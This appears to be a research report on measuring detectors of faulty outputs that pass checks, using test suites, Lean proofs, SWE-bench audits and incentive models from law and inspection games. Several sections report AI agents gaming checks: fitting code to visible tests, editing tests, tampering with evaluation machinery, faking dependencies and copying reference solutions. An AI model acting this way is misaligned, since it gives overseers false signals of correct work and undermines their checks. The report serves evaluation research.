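# Asymmetric evaluation metrics for detecting faulty outputs that look correct

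## Outputs that pass a check and are still wrong

A program can pass every test in its test suite and still be wrong. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, give an example two lines long. The task is to write a function `add` that returns the sum of its two arguments, and the answer is:

```
def add(x, y):
    return 2 * x
```

The task's two tests check that `add(1, 1)` returns 2 and `add(2, 2)` returns 4. The function passes both because it doubles its first argument and ignores its second, which gives the right sum only when the two are equal. `add(1, 2)` returns 2 instead of 3.

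A check is a procedure that an output must pass before anyone accepts it, such as running a test suite, grading by a language model, or human review. Roger and colleagues call an output that passes a real positive if it is correct and a fake positive if it is wrong. The difference matters more now that AI developers use checks to train models as well as to inspect finished work. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train models on programming and mathematics, the model writes many answers, an automatic check marks each one as a pass or a fail, and training makes the passing answers more likely. Fake positives earn the same reward as correct answers, so the producer of the outputs (a person, a model, or the training process that shapes the model) can gain by passing the check without being correct.

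### Why finitely many tests leave wrong programs standing

Each test checks a single input, so the two tests above constrain `add` only at (1, 1) and (2, 2). A third test with unequal arguments would expose `2 * x`, but other wrong functions would pass all three. A program that stores the expected answers and returns zero for every other input will pass any list of tests, however long.

Testing every input is rarely possible. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2^54 possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never establish that there are none. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes an exception, which is that testing every input does prove a function correct if it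 has finitely many inputs. This applies in principle to Dijkstra's multiplier, but his point was that exhaustive testing is of little practical help once the number of inputs grows large.

Running the same tests again does not help. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that a weak suite that accepts a wrong program accepts it every time, so the error does not average out as random noise would. A general-purpose correctness checker cannot replace the tests either. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen language model team cites Rice's theorem: no algorithm can decide, for every program, a non-trivial property of what that program computes.

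### What a proof checker certifies

A formal proof can cover all of a program's inputs at once. Lean is a language for writing mathematics that a computer can verify, and its core component, the kernel, checks that a proof establishes its theorem. In the running example, the theorem would be that `add(x, y)` equals x + y for all x and y, and an implementation that returns `2 * x` has no such proof. But the guarantee covers only the theorem as written. If the theorem were only that `add(x, x)` equals x + x for all x, the kernel would accept a proof that `2 * x` satisfies it.

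Errors of this kind are common in practice. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checkers over five collections of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems in total. The checkers produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them with a mechanical certificate of the fault, such as a counterexample. The total is not an error rate, because variants share problems. Some statements lacked a condition that the original problem required. One had contradictory conditions, which allowed a trivial proof to pass because anything follows from a contradiction. Others were faulty because subtraction on the natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0.

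Research mathematics carries the same risk. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) presents a result with a Lean-checked proof and reports a test in which an AI agent spent several hours looking for flaws in the paper's Lean code. The agent found one formal statement that did not match its published source and another that matched a false source. Proof checking rules out errors in the argument, but people still have to verify the wording of the claim.

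### Accident, fitting and tampering

A wrong output may pass a check by accident. *LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Bugs in Plausible Programs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a website that grades programming exercises automatically. The exercise is to determine whether three numbers between 1 and 10 are some arrangement of 5, 5 and 7. The faulty program checks only whether they add up to 17, so it wrongly accepts 5, 4, 8, yet it passes all four existing tests. Of the 1,000 permitted inputs, 75 add up to 17 and only 3 of those are arrangements of 5, 5 and 7, so the program is wrong on 72. Four random tests would miss all 72 about three-quarters of the time. Running all 1,000 inputs would have been easy in this case. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 3,440 such bugs in human-written programs that grading sites had deemed correct.

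A producer that can see the tests may also fit its output to them. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for this behaviour, gives a coding agent a folder containing the problem, a testing script and a file of test cases. It holds back a random 30% of the cases, up to ten, without telling the agent. An agent that copies the expected answers from the file into its program will pass the visible cases without solving the problem, and the held-back cases are meant to reveal this. The code alone may not show whether the agent fitted it to the tests on purpose. For example, `2 * x` could be a beginner's mistake or a deliberate fit to two known tests.

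In measurement tampering, the producer of an output alters the measurements used to check it. Roger and colleagues illustrate this with short Python programs in which a list, the "vault", starts out containing a "Diamond" object. Three printed measurements indicate whether the diamond is still there: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's text description contains the word "Diamond". One program removes the diamond but leaves a rock of equal hardness, and overwrites the functions that report shine and description. All three measurements then indicate that the diamond is still there, although it is gone. More tests of the same kind would not help, since any test that reads the description gets the forged one. The equivalent in ordinary programming is an agent that edits the test files so that the tests pass.

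Fitting and tampering both occur in real training runs. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team used an automated review to examine its model's attempts at software tasks. The review found overfitting to visible tests in 30.00% of attempts, tampering with tests in 3.69%, and tampering with the wider evaluation machinery in 8.25%. These figures are not rates of fake positives, because attempts that showed any of the three behaviours passed less often than the model's average of 59.99%, and many of them therefore failed the check. An agent can also tamper with the tests and still produce a correct answer, which is a real positive. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) includes some such episodes in its count of reward hacking, because it counts every edit to the tests.

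### Four outcomes and two kinds of error

An output is correct or wrong, and the check accepts or rejects it, which gives four outcomes.

| | Check accepts | Check rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is correct** | real positive | false alarm |
| **Output is wrong** | missed fault (a fake positive) | caught fault |

The missed-fault rate is the share of wrong outputs that the check accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. The false-alarm rate is undefined for a sample with no correct outputs, so *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) enters "N/A" instead of zero. The same terms apply to a detector, which examines outputs that have passed the check and flags those that seem wrong. The detector misses a fault when it leaves a wrong output unflagged, and it raises a false alarm when it flags a correct one.

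Different checks tend to make different errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the checks that developers use in training. Rules that compare an answer with a stored reference mostly err by rejecting correct answers, such as "0.5" when the reference is "1/2". Test suites mostly err by accepting faulty code. The original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, accept 15.30% of the samples that an extended suite rejects, though inspection showed that only about half of these were wrong. Model judges also lean towards accepting, and some have approved a response consisting of a single colon.

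Reducing wrong acceptances can increase wrong rejections. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) notes that adding tests can only lower the number of wrong programs that pass, but may cause correct programs to fail, for example because a new test input takes too long to run. It also describes a problem on which new tests removed 26 wrong acceptances and failed three programs that earlier verification had marked correct. Manual inspection supported the new results. The procedure used to label programs "correct" or "wrong" can therefore also err.

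### Why "false positive" is ambiguous

Researchers use "false positive" for opposite errors in work on checks (often called verifiers) and in work on bug detection. For a check, the positive event is acceptance, so a false positive is a wrong output that passes. Gupta and Joshi use the term this way, as does *The Verification Horizon*. In bug detection, the positive event is a reported defect, so a false positive is a warning about correct code. Liu and colleagues use this second meaning, as do *Improving MPI Error Detection and Repair with Large Language Models* (2026) and engineers at Meta in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026).

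A paper's field does not always settle what it means by "false positive" or "false negative". *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) is a software engineering paper on post-conditions, formal statements of what a program's output must satisfy, yet it calls a buggy program that gets through a "false positive". Roger and colleagues avoided "true positive" and "false positive" for their two kinds of passing output because those terms usually describe a model's predictions. In an appendix on detection thresholds, they then count an undetected fake positive as a "false negative". To avoid this ambiguity, the rest of this report uses "missed fault" and "false alarm" instead.

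### Precision, recall and the base rate

Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong outputs that the detector flags, which equals one minus its missed-fault rate. The ambiguity just described also affects these terms. For example, Gupta and Joshi report a precision of at least 0.99 for rule-based checkers in mathematics, meaning that nearly all accepted answers were correct. From here on, both terms refer to finding wrong outputs.

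Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of wrong outputs among those the detector examines. Suppose 1,000 outputs have passed a test suite and 100 of them are wrong, a base rate of 10%. The same 100 would remain whether the suite had caught 900 of 1,000 wrong outputs or 100 of 200, so the base rate alone does not measure how good the suite is.

Now suppose a detector flags 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones. It flags 80 of the 100 wrong outputs and 90 of the 900 correct ones, so fewer than half of its 170 flags point at a real fault. With the same two rates and a different base rate, the result changes a great deal:

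| Wrong outputs among 1,000 | Wrong and flagged | Correct but flagged | Precision | Missed faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% | 2 |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% | 20 |
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% | 100 |

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor guide here. At a base rate of 10%, the detector gives 890 correct verdicts out of 1,000. A detector that never flags anything gives 900 but misses every fault.

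Precision also needs a baseline. Flagging outputs at random gives a precision equal to the base rate, and flagging every output gives 100% recall. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) shows both problems in real tools. It tests whether warnings from static analysers, which inspect code without running it, pick out the insecure programs among working AI-written ones. Most insecure programs drew no warning, and a program with a warning was barely more likely to be insecure than one picked at random. On one benchmark recall was high, but the analysers flagged secure and insecure programs alike.

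Benchmark designers usually choose the base rate. In the collection of programming problems that the `2 * x` example illustrates, Roger and colleagues made 5% of the harder training examples fake positives and 40% real positives, so about one passing program in nine was wrong. They raised the share of fake positives to 40% in the validation set to get a more reliable measurement. As a result, the same detector would have far higher precision on the validation set than on the training mix.

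## Deciding whether missed faults deserve more weight

Precision and recall count a detector's errors but leave open how much each kind of error matters. In an appendix on their choice of metric, Roger and colleagues argue that the two kinds matter unequally when an AI system has an incentive to make its measurements come out positive. Their example is a model trained to write code that appears right under testing. The argument has four premises:

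1. The producer gains when its output passes the check.
2. The wrong outputs that matter therefore gather among the outputs that pass.
3. Accepting a wrong output does harm later, because faulty code enters the codebase.
4. Rejecting correct code that looks wrong does less harm, because it only pushes the producer towards code that is correct and also looks correct.

Roger and colleagues use this argument to justify testing detectors only on passing outputs. It could also support the stronger claim that a detector's missed faults should count for more than its false alarms, depending on how far each premise holds.

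### Testing the premises

The first premise is true by construction in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the pass is the reward, but elsewhere it needs evidence. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes agents that had to get software repositories running. In one case the tests passed only because the agent had written a stand-in for a missing dependency (outside software that the program needs). Telling agents not to replace missing dependencies made this less common but did not end it, though the samples were small. So an agent may work towards the pass even when its instructions forbid the shortcut.

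The second premise contains two claims. One is mere bookkeeping: the check has already stopped the wrong outputs that fail it, so only those that pass can go on to do harm. The other is that the incentive adds to their number, which does not follow from the first premise alone. The producer must also be able to find wrong outputs that pass, and faking must pay better than honest work. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) expresses this as an inequality. An agent cheats if and only if

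max [r − λφ(r)] > R_h

where r is the reward that the agent obtains by cheating, φ(r) is the probability that the evaluator catches it, λ sets how heavily detection counts against the agent, and R_h is the reward for honest work. The maximum is over all the rewards that the agent could obtain by cheating. If two tasks differ only in how easily the evaluator catches cheats, the one with weaker detection attracts at least as much cheating. An audit that reruns the work on fresh data deters only those cheats whose advantage disappears on the new data. Among the hacks that passed such an audit, the rerun typically matched the score that the agent had seen, with a median difference of 0.01.

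How common fakes are therefore varies with the task and the check. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on an open model for office work, describes an audit of 4,352 attempts in which its developers confirmed four cases of reward hacking, all from repeated runs of one task. They blamed defects in the tasks and the evaluation software more than any strategy by the model. The rate was about one attempt in a thousand, whereas the Qwen Team's review found overfitting to visible tests in 30%. The two reviews used different definitions, and the Occamy audit left out ordinary errors, which can also pass a check. Its developers also found practice tasks that required abilities the model did not have, such as reading images without a working connection to an image service. No honest attempt could succeed at such a task, so any answer that earned a reward was a plausible fabrication.

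The strength of the third premise depends on what happens after a faulty output is accepted. Faulty code in a live product can do damage at once, while a fake positive in a training run is one rewarded example among many. Roger and colleagues write that they can tolerate some tampering, provided that detection eventually learns from the failures and reduces the proportion of tampering to zero. The premise is therefore stronger for code that people use, and for faults that training rewards repeatedly, than for a single mistaken reward.

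The fourth premise needs the most support. Rejection improves the producer's work only if there is a version that is correct and looks correct, the producer can find it, and the rejection depends on something the producer can change. For example, a programmer whose correct program exceeds a time limit can make it faster, but rewriting won't help if a detector flags correct programs at random.

False alarms also make honest work less rewarding. Kaplow (2012), in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, analyses this effect in law, where the prospect of sanctions deters harmful acts but also discourages useful acts that might be punished by mistake. For instance, a firm may avoid a promotional price because it could look like an attempt to drive out competitors. In his model, requiring stronger evidence for sanctions can even increase the number of harmless acts that courts punish, because people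 then commit more harmless acts. A low count of false alarms may likewise mean that producers have stopped doing the kind of work that triggers them.

### Which outputs to test, and how to weigh the errors

The argument bears on both which outputs to include when testing a detector and how to weigh missed faults against false alarms on those outputs. These two choices are easy to confuse.

The first two premises support testing on passing outputs only. A detector that only recognises outputs that fail the check adds nothing, because the check has already rejected them. Roger and colleagues call their metric, the Real vs Fake AUROC, asymmetric because it ignores outputs that fail the check. It is the probability that a detector scores a randomly drawn real positive above a randomly drawn fake positive. Among passing outputs, it uses no threshold and no separate penalties for missed faults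 and false alarms, so it gives missed faults no extra weight.

Weighing the errors requires a cost ratio, the harm of one missed fault divided by the harm of one false alarm, and none of the premises gives its value. The earlier detector examined 1,000 passing outputs, 100 of them wrong, and it missed 20 faults and raised 90 false alarms. If each error does one unit of harm, the detector's errors do 110 units, compared with 100 units if no detector is used. If a missed fault does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the totals are 290 units with the detector and 1,000 without it. Testing on passing outputs is equally appropriate at either ratio.

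The fourth premise also concerns code that a detector does not examine, because it is about correct code that looks wrong, which the check rejects. A detector's false alarms fall on correct code that has passed the check and so looks right by the check's standard. This is the kind of code that the premise is meant to encourage, yet a false alarm takes away the producer's reward for writing it.

### How false alarms make faking more attractive

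A calculation with invented numbers shows the harm such false alarms can do. Suppose the producer receives a reward of 10 for a pass. Honest work takes effort valued at 1 and passes half the time, so its expected value is 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. Faking takes no effort and always passes the first check. A detector then examines every output that has passed, and a flagged output receives no reward.

If the detector catches a share c of the fakes, a fake is worth 10 × (1 − c) on average. With no false alarms, honest work is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4, so the detector must catch more than 60% of fakes to make a fake worth less than honest work. If the detector also flags 20% of honest passing outputs, honest work is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 3, and the detector must catch more than 70%.

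| Honest passes wrongly flagged | Value of honest work | Share of fakes the detector must catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | more than 60% |
| 20% | 3 | more than 70% |
| 40% | 2 | more than 80% |
| 60% | 1 | more than 90% |
| 80% | 0 | no share is enough |

A detector with fewer missed faults can therefore lead to more fakes. Suppose that detector A catches 65% of fakes and raises no false alarms, while detector B catches 68% but flags 20% of honest passes. Honest work is then worth more than a fake under A (4 versus 3.5) but less under B (3 versus 3.2). Someone who compared only missed-fault rates would choose B and give the producer a reason to fake.

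This calculation gives the minimum catch rate at which honest work has a higher average payoff than faking. It leaves out the harm that an accepted fake does, so the cost ratio then helps decide whether to aim for a higher catch rate. The calculation also assumes that the producer compares average payoffs. A training process doesn't compare them in advance, but it does reinforce whatever gets more reward.

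In this example, one percentage point of false alarms weakens the incentive half as much as one point of missed faults, because honest work reaches the detector only half the time. If honest work always passed the first check, the two errors would weaken it equally. Equal weight is also the standard result in the economics of crime, as Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, explain. A person who is indifferent to risk refrains from a crime when

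sanction / gain > 1 / (1 − ε₁ − ε₂)

where ε₁ is the probability of convicting an innocent person (a false alarm) and ε₂ the probability of acquitting a guilty one (a missed fault). Only the sum of the two matters. For people who dislike risk, wrongful convictions weaken deterrence more than wrongful acquittals do, which is the reverse of giving missed faults more weight. Rizzolli and Stanca ran two laboratory experiments in which participants could steal from one another. Both errors weakened deterrence, and wrongful convictions weakened it more, but the difference disappeared once the researchers held the expected gain from stealing constant. Rizzolli and Saraceno (2013) add that when punishment itself is costly, wrongful convictions can cost society more than wrongful acquittals.

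The right weights also depend on what the overseer wants to minimize. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) studies a customer who buys text or code from an AI provider and cannot see whether the provider used its best model or a cheaper one. The customer can base payment on the result of an automatic check. In the simplest case, the best model passes with probability s, the cheaper one passes with probability w, and the best model costs b more to run. The provider needs a payment of at least b / (s − w) per pass to prefer the best model. A one-point rise in w and a one-point fall in s increase this payment equally. The customer's average spending is s times the payment, or b / (1 − w/s), so it depends on the ratio w/s. If s is 80% and w is 20%, a one-point rise in w increases that ratio about four times as much as a one-point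 fall in s.

A customer who wants the smallest possible payment per pass should therefore weigh the two errors equally, while one who wants to spend the least on average should give more weight to passes by the cheap model. Saig and colleagues prove matching results for any number of models and quality scores. Such a pass is only loosely comparable to a missed fault, because the cheap model's output may be correct.

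### Limits on missed faults from cost and reward

Drug approval poses a similar problem, and there the applicant's incentives set a definite limit on missed faults. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) models a regulator (the principal) and a drug company (the agent) that knows whether its drug works. In its example, a clinical trial costs $10 million, and an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of approval. If approval is worth $100 million, a trial of an ineffective drug loses $5 million on average, so no company runs one. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same trial earns $40 million on average. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, and an 80% chance of approval for effective drugs, 56% of approved drugs would then be ineffective.

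The regulator can make bluffing unprofitable by keeping the approval rate for ineffective drugs at or below the cost of a trial divided by the profit from approval. In the $1 billion case, the limit is 1%. Bates and colleagues applied this rule to simplified versions of the US Food and Drug Administration's protocols, with trial costs of $50 million. When the agency requires two successful trials, a placebo has a 0.0625% chance of approval, and submitting one loses money on average even if approval would bring a profit of $10 billion. If the profit is $100 billion, submitting a placebo gains $13 million on average. Under a looser protocol that requires only one success in two trials, the chance of approval is 4.94%, and submitting a placebo gains $444 million on average at a profit of $10 billion.

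This limit does not depend on harm to patients. In a simulation by Bates and colleagues, an effective drug did ten times as much good as an ineffective one did harm for severe diseases, and four-sevenths as much for milder ones. If a false alarm only loses the good that an effective drug would have done, the cost ratio of a missed fault to a false alarm is 0.1 for severe diseases and 1.75 for milder ones, but the limit on missed faults is the same. The limit can also be looser than the usual 5% standard. If approval is worth only five times the cost of a trial, the limit is 20%, and the 5% standard keeps effective drugs off the market without deterring any more bluffers.

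The rule does not carry over directly to AI-written code. A company with an ineffective drug can either run a trial anyway or stay out, but a coding model can also do the work honestly, so false alarms affect its choice and not the company's. The company is also deterred by the cost of the trial. If a fake were free to submit, the limit would be zero. In the payoff example, faking is unattractive only because the producer gives up the value of honest work.

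*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) reviews later studies that extend the model to risk-averse companies and to several companies at once. False alarms matter in these models too, because they affect which companies apply. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) shows that a stricter threshold reduces approvals of ineffective products but may discourage companies with effective ones from applying.

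### When the overseer can choose whether to inspect

The calculations so far assume that the overseer always runs the detector. Inspection games, which researchers developed for arms control in the 1960s, allow the inspector to choose as well. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, treat them as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives a condition under which following the rules pays better than breaking them when inspection takes place:

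missed-fault rate < b/(b + d) − false-alarm rate × f/(b + d)

Here b is the violator's loss if caught, d is the violator's gain if not caught, and f is the loss that a false alarm causes someone who follows the rules. All three are measured against following the rules without a false alarm. In the payoff example, honest work is worth 4, so b is 4 and d is 6. A false alarm lowers the payoff by 10 but can happen only in the half of cases where honest work passes, so f is 5. The condition gives the same minimum catch rates of 60% and 70%, although the example breaks Avenhaus's assumption that f is smaller than b.

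Even when this condition holds, violations may continue. If everyone follows the rules, inspection produces only false alarms, so the inspector has reason to stop. Breaking the rules then becomes worthwhile again. In Avenhaus's model, the inspector ends up inspecting some of the time, and the other side violates some of the time. A higher false-alarm rate leads to more violations because it makes inspection less worthwhile.

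Heavier penalties may not reduce violations. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) sets out the basic game, in which an inspector loses k by inspecting and gains r by catching a violation. Inspecting and not inspecting are equally good for the inspector when the violation rate equals k/r, so the rate settles there whatever the penalty. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes the same effect in a game between a model that solves tasks and a model that audits it. A larger penalty for the solver makes the auditor inspect less often and leaves the solver's rate of good behaviour unchanged. Researchers call this the "paradox of penalties" and have debated how well it holds in repeated games and games with more players.

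An inspector can avoid the problem by committing to inspect. In another version of Avenhaus's game, the inspector always inspects and credibly announces a false-alarm rate in advance. A lower rate means more missed faults. The inspector's best choice is the lowest rate at which the other side does at least as well by following the rules as by breaking them, and the other side then complies. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) finds a similar benefit from commitment when the inspector has a limited number of visits, but compliance lasts only while visits remain. In the payoff example, a detector that examined only a random half of the passing outputs could catch at most 50% of fakes, too few to make honest work the better choice even if the detector made no mistakes.

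### Questions to ask before giving missed faults more weight

1. Does the producer gain from a pass, and can it adapt to the result? If neither is true, there is no reason to expect more fakes than ordinary mistakes would produce.
2. How often does honest work pass, and what does a fake cost? These figures, together with the reward, determine the minimum catch rate. If honest work can never pass, the task needs repair before anyone tunes a detector.
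3. What happens after acceptance? Code that goes straight into a product calls for a different cost ratio from code that another reviewer will inspect, or from one rewarded example in a long training run.
4. Can the producer do anything about a false alarm? Reading a sample of wrongly flagged outputs should show whether the detector objects to something fixable, such as slow code, or flags correct work with no pattern that the producer could act on.
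5. How many correct outputs that passed the check does the detector flag? Without this figure, nobody can tell whether a lower missed-fault rate has made honest work more attractive or less.
6. Will the overseer keep running the detector when it finds nothing? If a long quiet period would lead the overseer to switch it off, the catch rate measured while it was running overstates the deterrent.

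## Finding out which passing outputs are wrong

Calculating a detector's catch rate or false-alarm rate requires labels that show which outputs are correct and which are wrong in a sample that passed the check. The check can't provide these labels, because it accepted every output in the sample. Every other source of labels takes time or money and gets some labels wrong.

Labels can greatly change a headline figure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 it published estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes.

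The right label also depends on the question being asked. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revision of a benchmark built from real software projects, describes a model that copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. The model still solved only 237 of those tasks once the developers blocked GitHub. Copied code may be correct, so it is a real positive for someone who wants to use it, but it is weak evidence that the model can do the task. The methods below deal only with whether the output is correct.

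### Larger test suites

The most direct method is to run more tests. The 2023 project EvalPlus did this for HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks. To make new inputs, a language model writes some typical ones, and a program then varies them while keeping their types, for instance by changing numbers or shuffling lists (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026, *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*). Running a trusted solution on each input gives the expected output. According to Gupta and Joshi, running 80 times as many tests lowered the share of tasks that models solved by up to 19.3–28.9%. The trusted solutions can also be wrong, as 11% of HumanEval's were.

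More tests of the same kind bring diminishing returns. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, collected 1,840 contest problems with an average of about 37 wrong human submissions each. As they added random tests, the share of wrong submissions caught levelled off below 100%, because the tests tended to catch the same faults. They approximate the effect by converting n tests into a smaller number of independent ones:

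effective tests = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

share of faults caught ≈ 1 − (1 − p)^(effective tests)

Here p is the average chance that one test exposes a fault, and ρ is the average correlation between tests. If p is 10% and ρ is 0.05, a hundred tests catch about 83% of faults, as many as about 17 independent tests would. However many tests are added at that correlation, they never catch more than 20 independent tests would, which is about 88% of faults.

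Tests that target likely mistakes do better. Ma and colleagues designed tests using people's correct and incorrect solutions, and the tests caught 90.62% of wrong submissions. But they rejected every known wrong submission on only 32.58% of problems. The researchers also took AI-written solutions that had passed the tests in LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems, and submitted them to the contest site LeetCode. LeetCode's tests found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones.

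Large programs are harder to test than contest solutions. SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark in most of the audits below, has 500 tasks from real Python projects. For each task, the model reads an issue description and writes a patch, a set of edits to the project's code. The benchmark then runs tests that came with the developers' fix, called the reference patch.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) extended these tests in two stages. A language model first wrote tests for relevant code that the existing tests did not run. It then wrote faulty variants of the reference patch that still passed, and added tests to reject them. In one task, the original tests used only text passwords, so 25 AI-written patches passed even though they failed to convert a password to text before handing it to another program. Overall, 30 leading systems had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original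 tests, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%). The top system's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which put it in fifth place.

Yu and colleagues call the rejected patches incorrect, which assumes that the new tests are right. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that, before the main evaluation, they found 53 tasks with new tests tied to particular behaviour of the reference patch, and revised or removed those tests. Any such tests that remained would reject correct patches and inflate the 19.78% figure.

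An experiment can show whether a suite needs strengthening without anyone having to judge individual patches. *Veritas* (2026) tested DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, by deleting one block of edits at a time from the reference patch. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one incomplete patch still received full marks. However, not every deletion creates a fault. When the researchers deleted single lines instead, 50 tasks gave full marks, and on at least 18 of those the missing line was only a comment or documentation.

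### Differential testing against a reference

Differential testing runs two programs on the same input and compares what they do. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, used it on 877 passing patches from three AI tools.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. Wang and colleagues began with the simpler step of running all the others as well, which exposed 68 wrong patches, or 7.8%.

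PatchDiff looks for differences between two patches that the developers' tests might not reveal. It finds functions that lead to the edited code and prompts a language model to write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. It keeps a test only if the test passes all 20 runs with one patch and fails at least once with the other. PatchDiff found such a test for 260 patches, or 29.6%. On a subset of 133 patches, it found one for 56, while two general-purpose test generators found none.

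A patch that differs from the reference may still be correct. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide on the other 51, mostly because the issue did not specify the relevant behaviour. For example, one patch allowed a chart to be saved and reloaded but dropped the object that draws it, and the issue did not cover whether that object should be kept.

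If the rate of 22 in 77 holds for all 260, about 74 of them are wrong. The developers' tests had also exposed 23 wrong patches for which PatchDiff found no difference, bringing the total to about 97 of 877. Wang and colleagues report this share as 11.0% and estimate that wrong patches inflated the tools' resolution rates (the share of tasks solved) by 6.4 percentage points on average.

The true rate could be well above 11%. That estimate treats all 51 undecided patches as correct, and if all 51 were wrong, the rate would be about 31%. PatchDiff also missed about a third (23 of 68) of the patches that the developers' tests had shown to be wrong, and it probably missed some that those tests did not catch either. For sampling error, Wang and colleagues give a margin of 9.39 points on the inspected sample, which puts the rate between about 8% and 14% if the undecided patches are correct.

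Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, applied a similar comparison to the data used to train an open coding model. The developers of that data had kept each patch because it passed its tests. Rajan ran 873 patches whose text differed from the reference:

| Definition of a faulty patch | Share of 873 |
|---|---|
| Behaves differently from the reference on some input | 60.7% |
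| Behaves differently on an input that the issue describes | 19.4% |
| A model reviewer judges that difference to be a wrong fix | 6.9% |

Most of the differences on inputs that the issue describes were harmless, such as a different order or format. In 15 cases the trained model's patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did. One of the wrong fixes loaded only 400 of 589 components. A second model reviewed the same cases, and the rate was 6.4% when both reviewers had to agree and 10.5% when either was enough. No person labelled any of the cases. The comparisons cost $45.88 in model fees, so differential testing is cheap, but it requires an existing reference.

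### Tasks that accept a wrong patch and patches that are wrong

Some audits measure how many tasks have a wrong patch that passes, whether or not any ordinary model has submitted it. Gupta and Joshi cite one in which an attacker obtained a passing patch known to be wrong on 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. The figure appears to come from an earlier version of Rajan's study. In the November 2026 version, 14 of 49 tasks (28.6%) seemed to have such a patch before comparison with the reference patch. The comparison reduced the count to 11 (22.4%), because on three tasks every passing "wrong" patch was the reference fix or a trivial rewording of it.

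The rate also depends on the attacker. It rose to 57.8% with a stronger model as attacker, on the same tasks and tests. Rajan therefore recommends naming the attacker when reporting such a rate.

A benchmark whose tests would accept many wrong patches may still receive few of them. On DeepSWE, a third of the tasks in the *Veritas* experiment gave full marks to an incomplete patch. Yet when Rajan had a model review 1,344 passing patches from DeepSWE's public leaderboard, it judged only 12 wrong, or 0.9%. Other benchmarks appear to have a much higher rate. Rajan cites TestJack, an audit that wrote new tests for each attempt and rejected 34.4% of 4,487 passing attempts across five benchmarks. The share of tasks that accept a wrong patch indicates what a producer could exploit, but a detector's precision depends on the share of accepted patches that are wrong.

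### Disagreement among generated programs

Without a reference, programs can still serve as checks on one another. If two programs for the same task give different outputs for the same input, and only one output is correct, at least one program is wrong. Valentin and colleagues turn this into a measure called incoherence, the probability that two programs sampled from the same model disagree on a randomly chosen input. They prove that

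incoherence ≤ 2 × error

where error is the probability that one sampled program gives the wrong output. Two programs can disagree only if the first is wrong or the second is, and each has the same chance of being wrong. If two programs disagree 30% of the time, then, the model's error on that task is at least 15%.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on HumanEval and MBPP, with ten programs per task and 1,000 inputs. Of the tasks on which a model made errors, disagreement revealed 69% on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval. There were no false alarms, because a model that makes no errors on a task never disagrees with itself. More programs help, but at a price. For GPT-4o on MBPP:

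| Programs per task | Tasks with errors that were caught | Cost of generating the programs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | $1.76 |
| 10 | 72% | $8.81 |
| 50 | 81% | $43.95 |

The guarantee applies to tasks rather than individual programs, so disagreement shows that the model sometimes fails on a task, but not which program is wrong. It also assumes that each input has a single correct output. If the task is to return any prime factor of a number, two correct programs could return different answers for 6.

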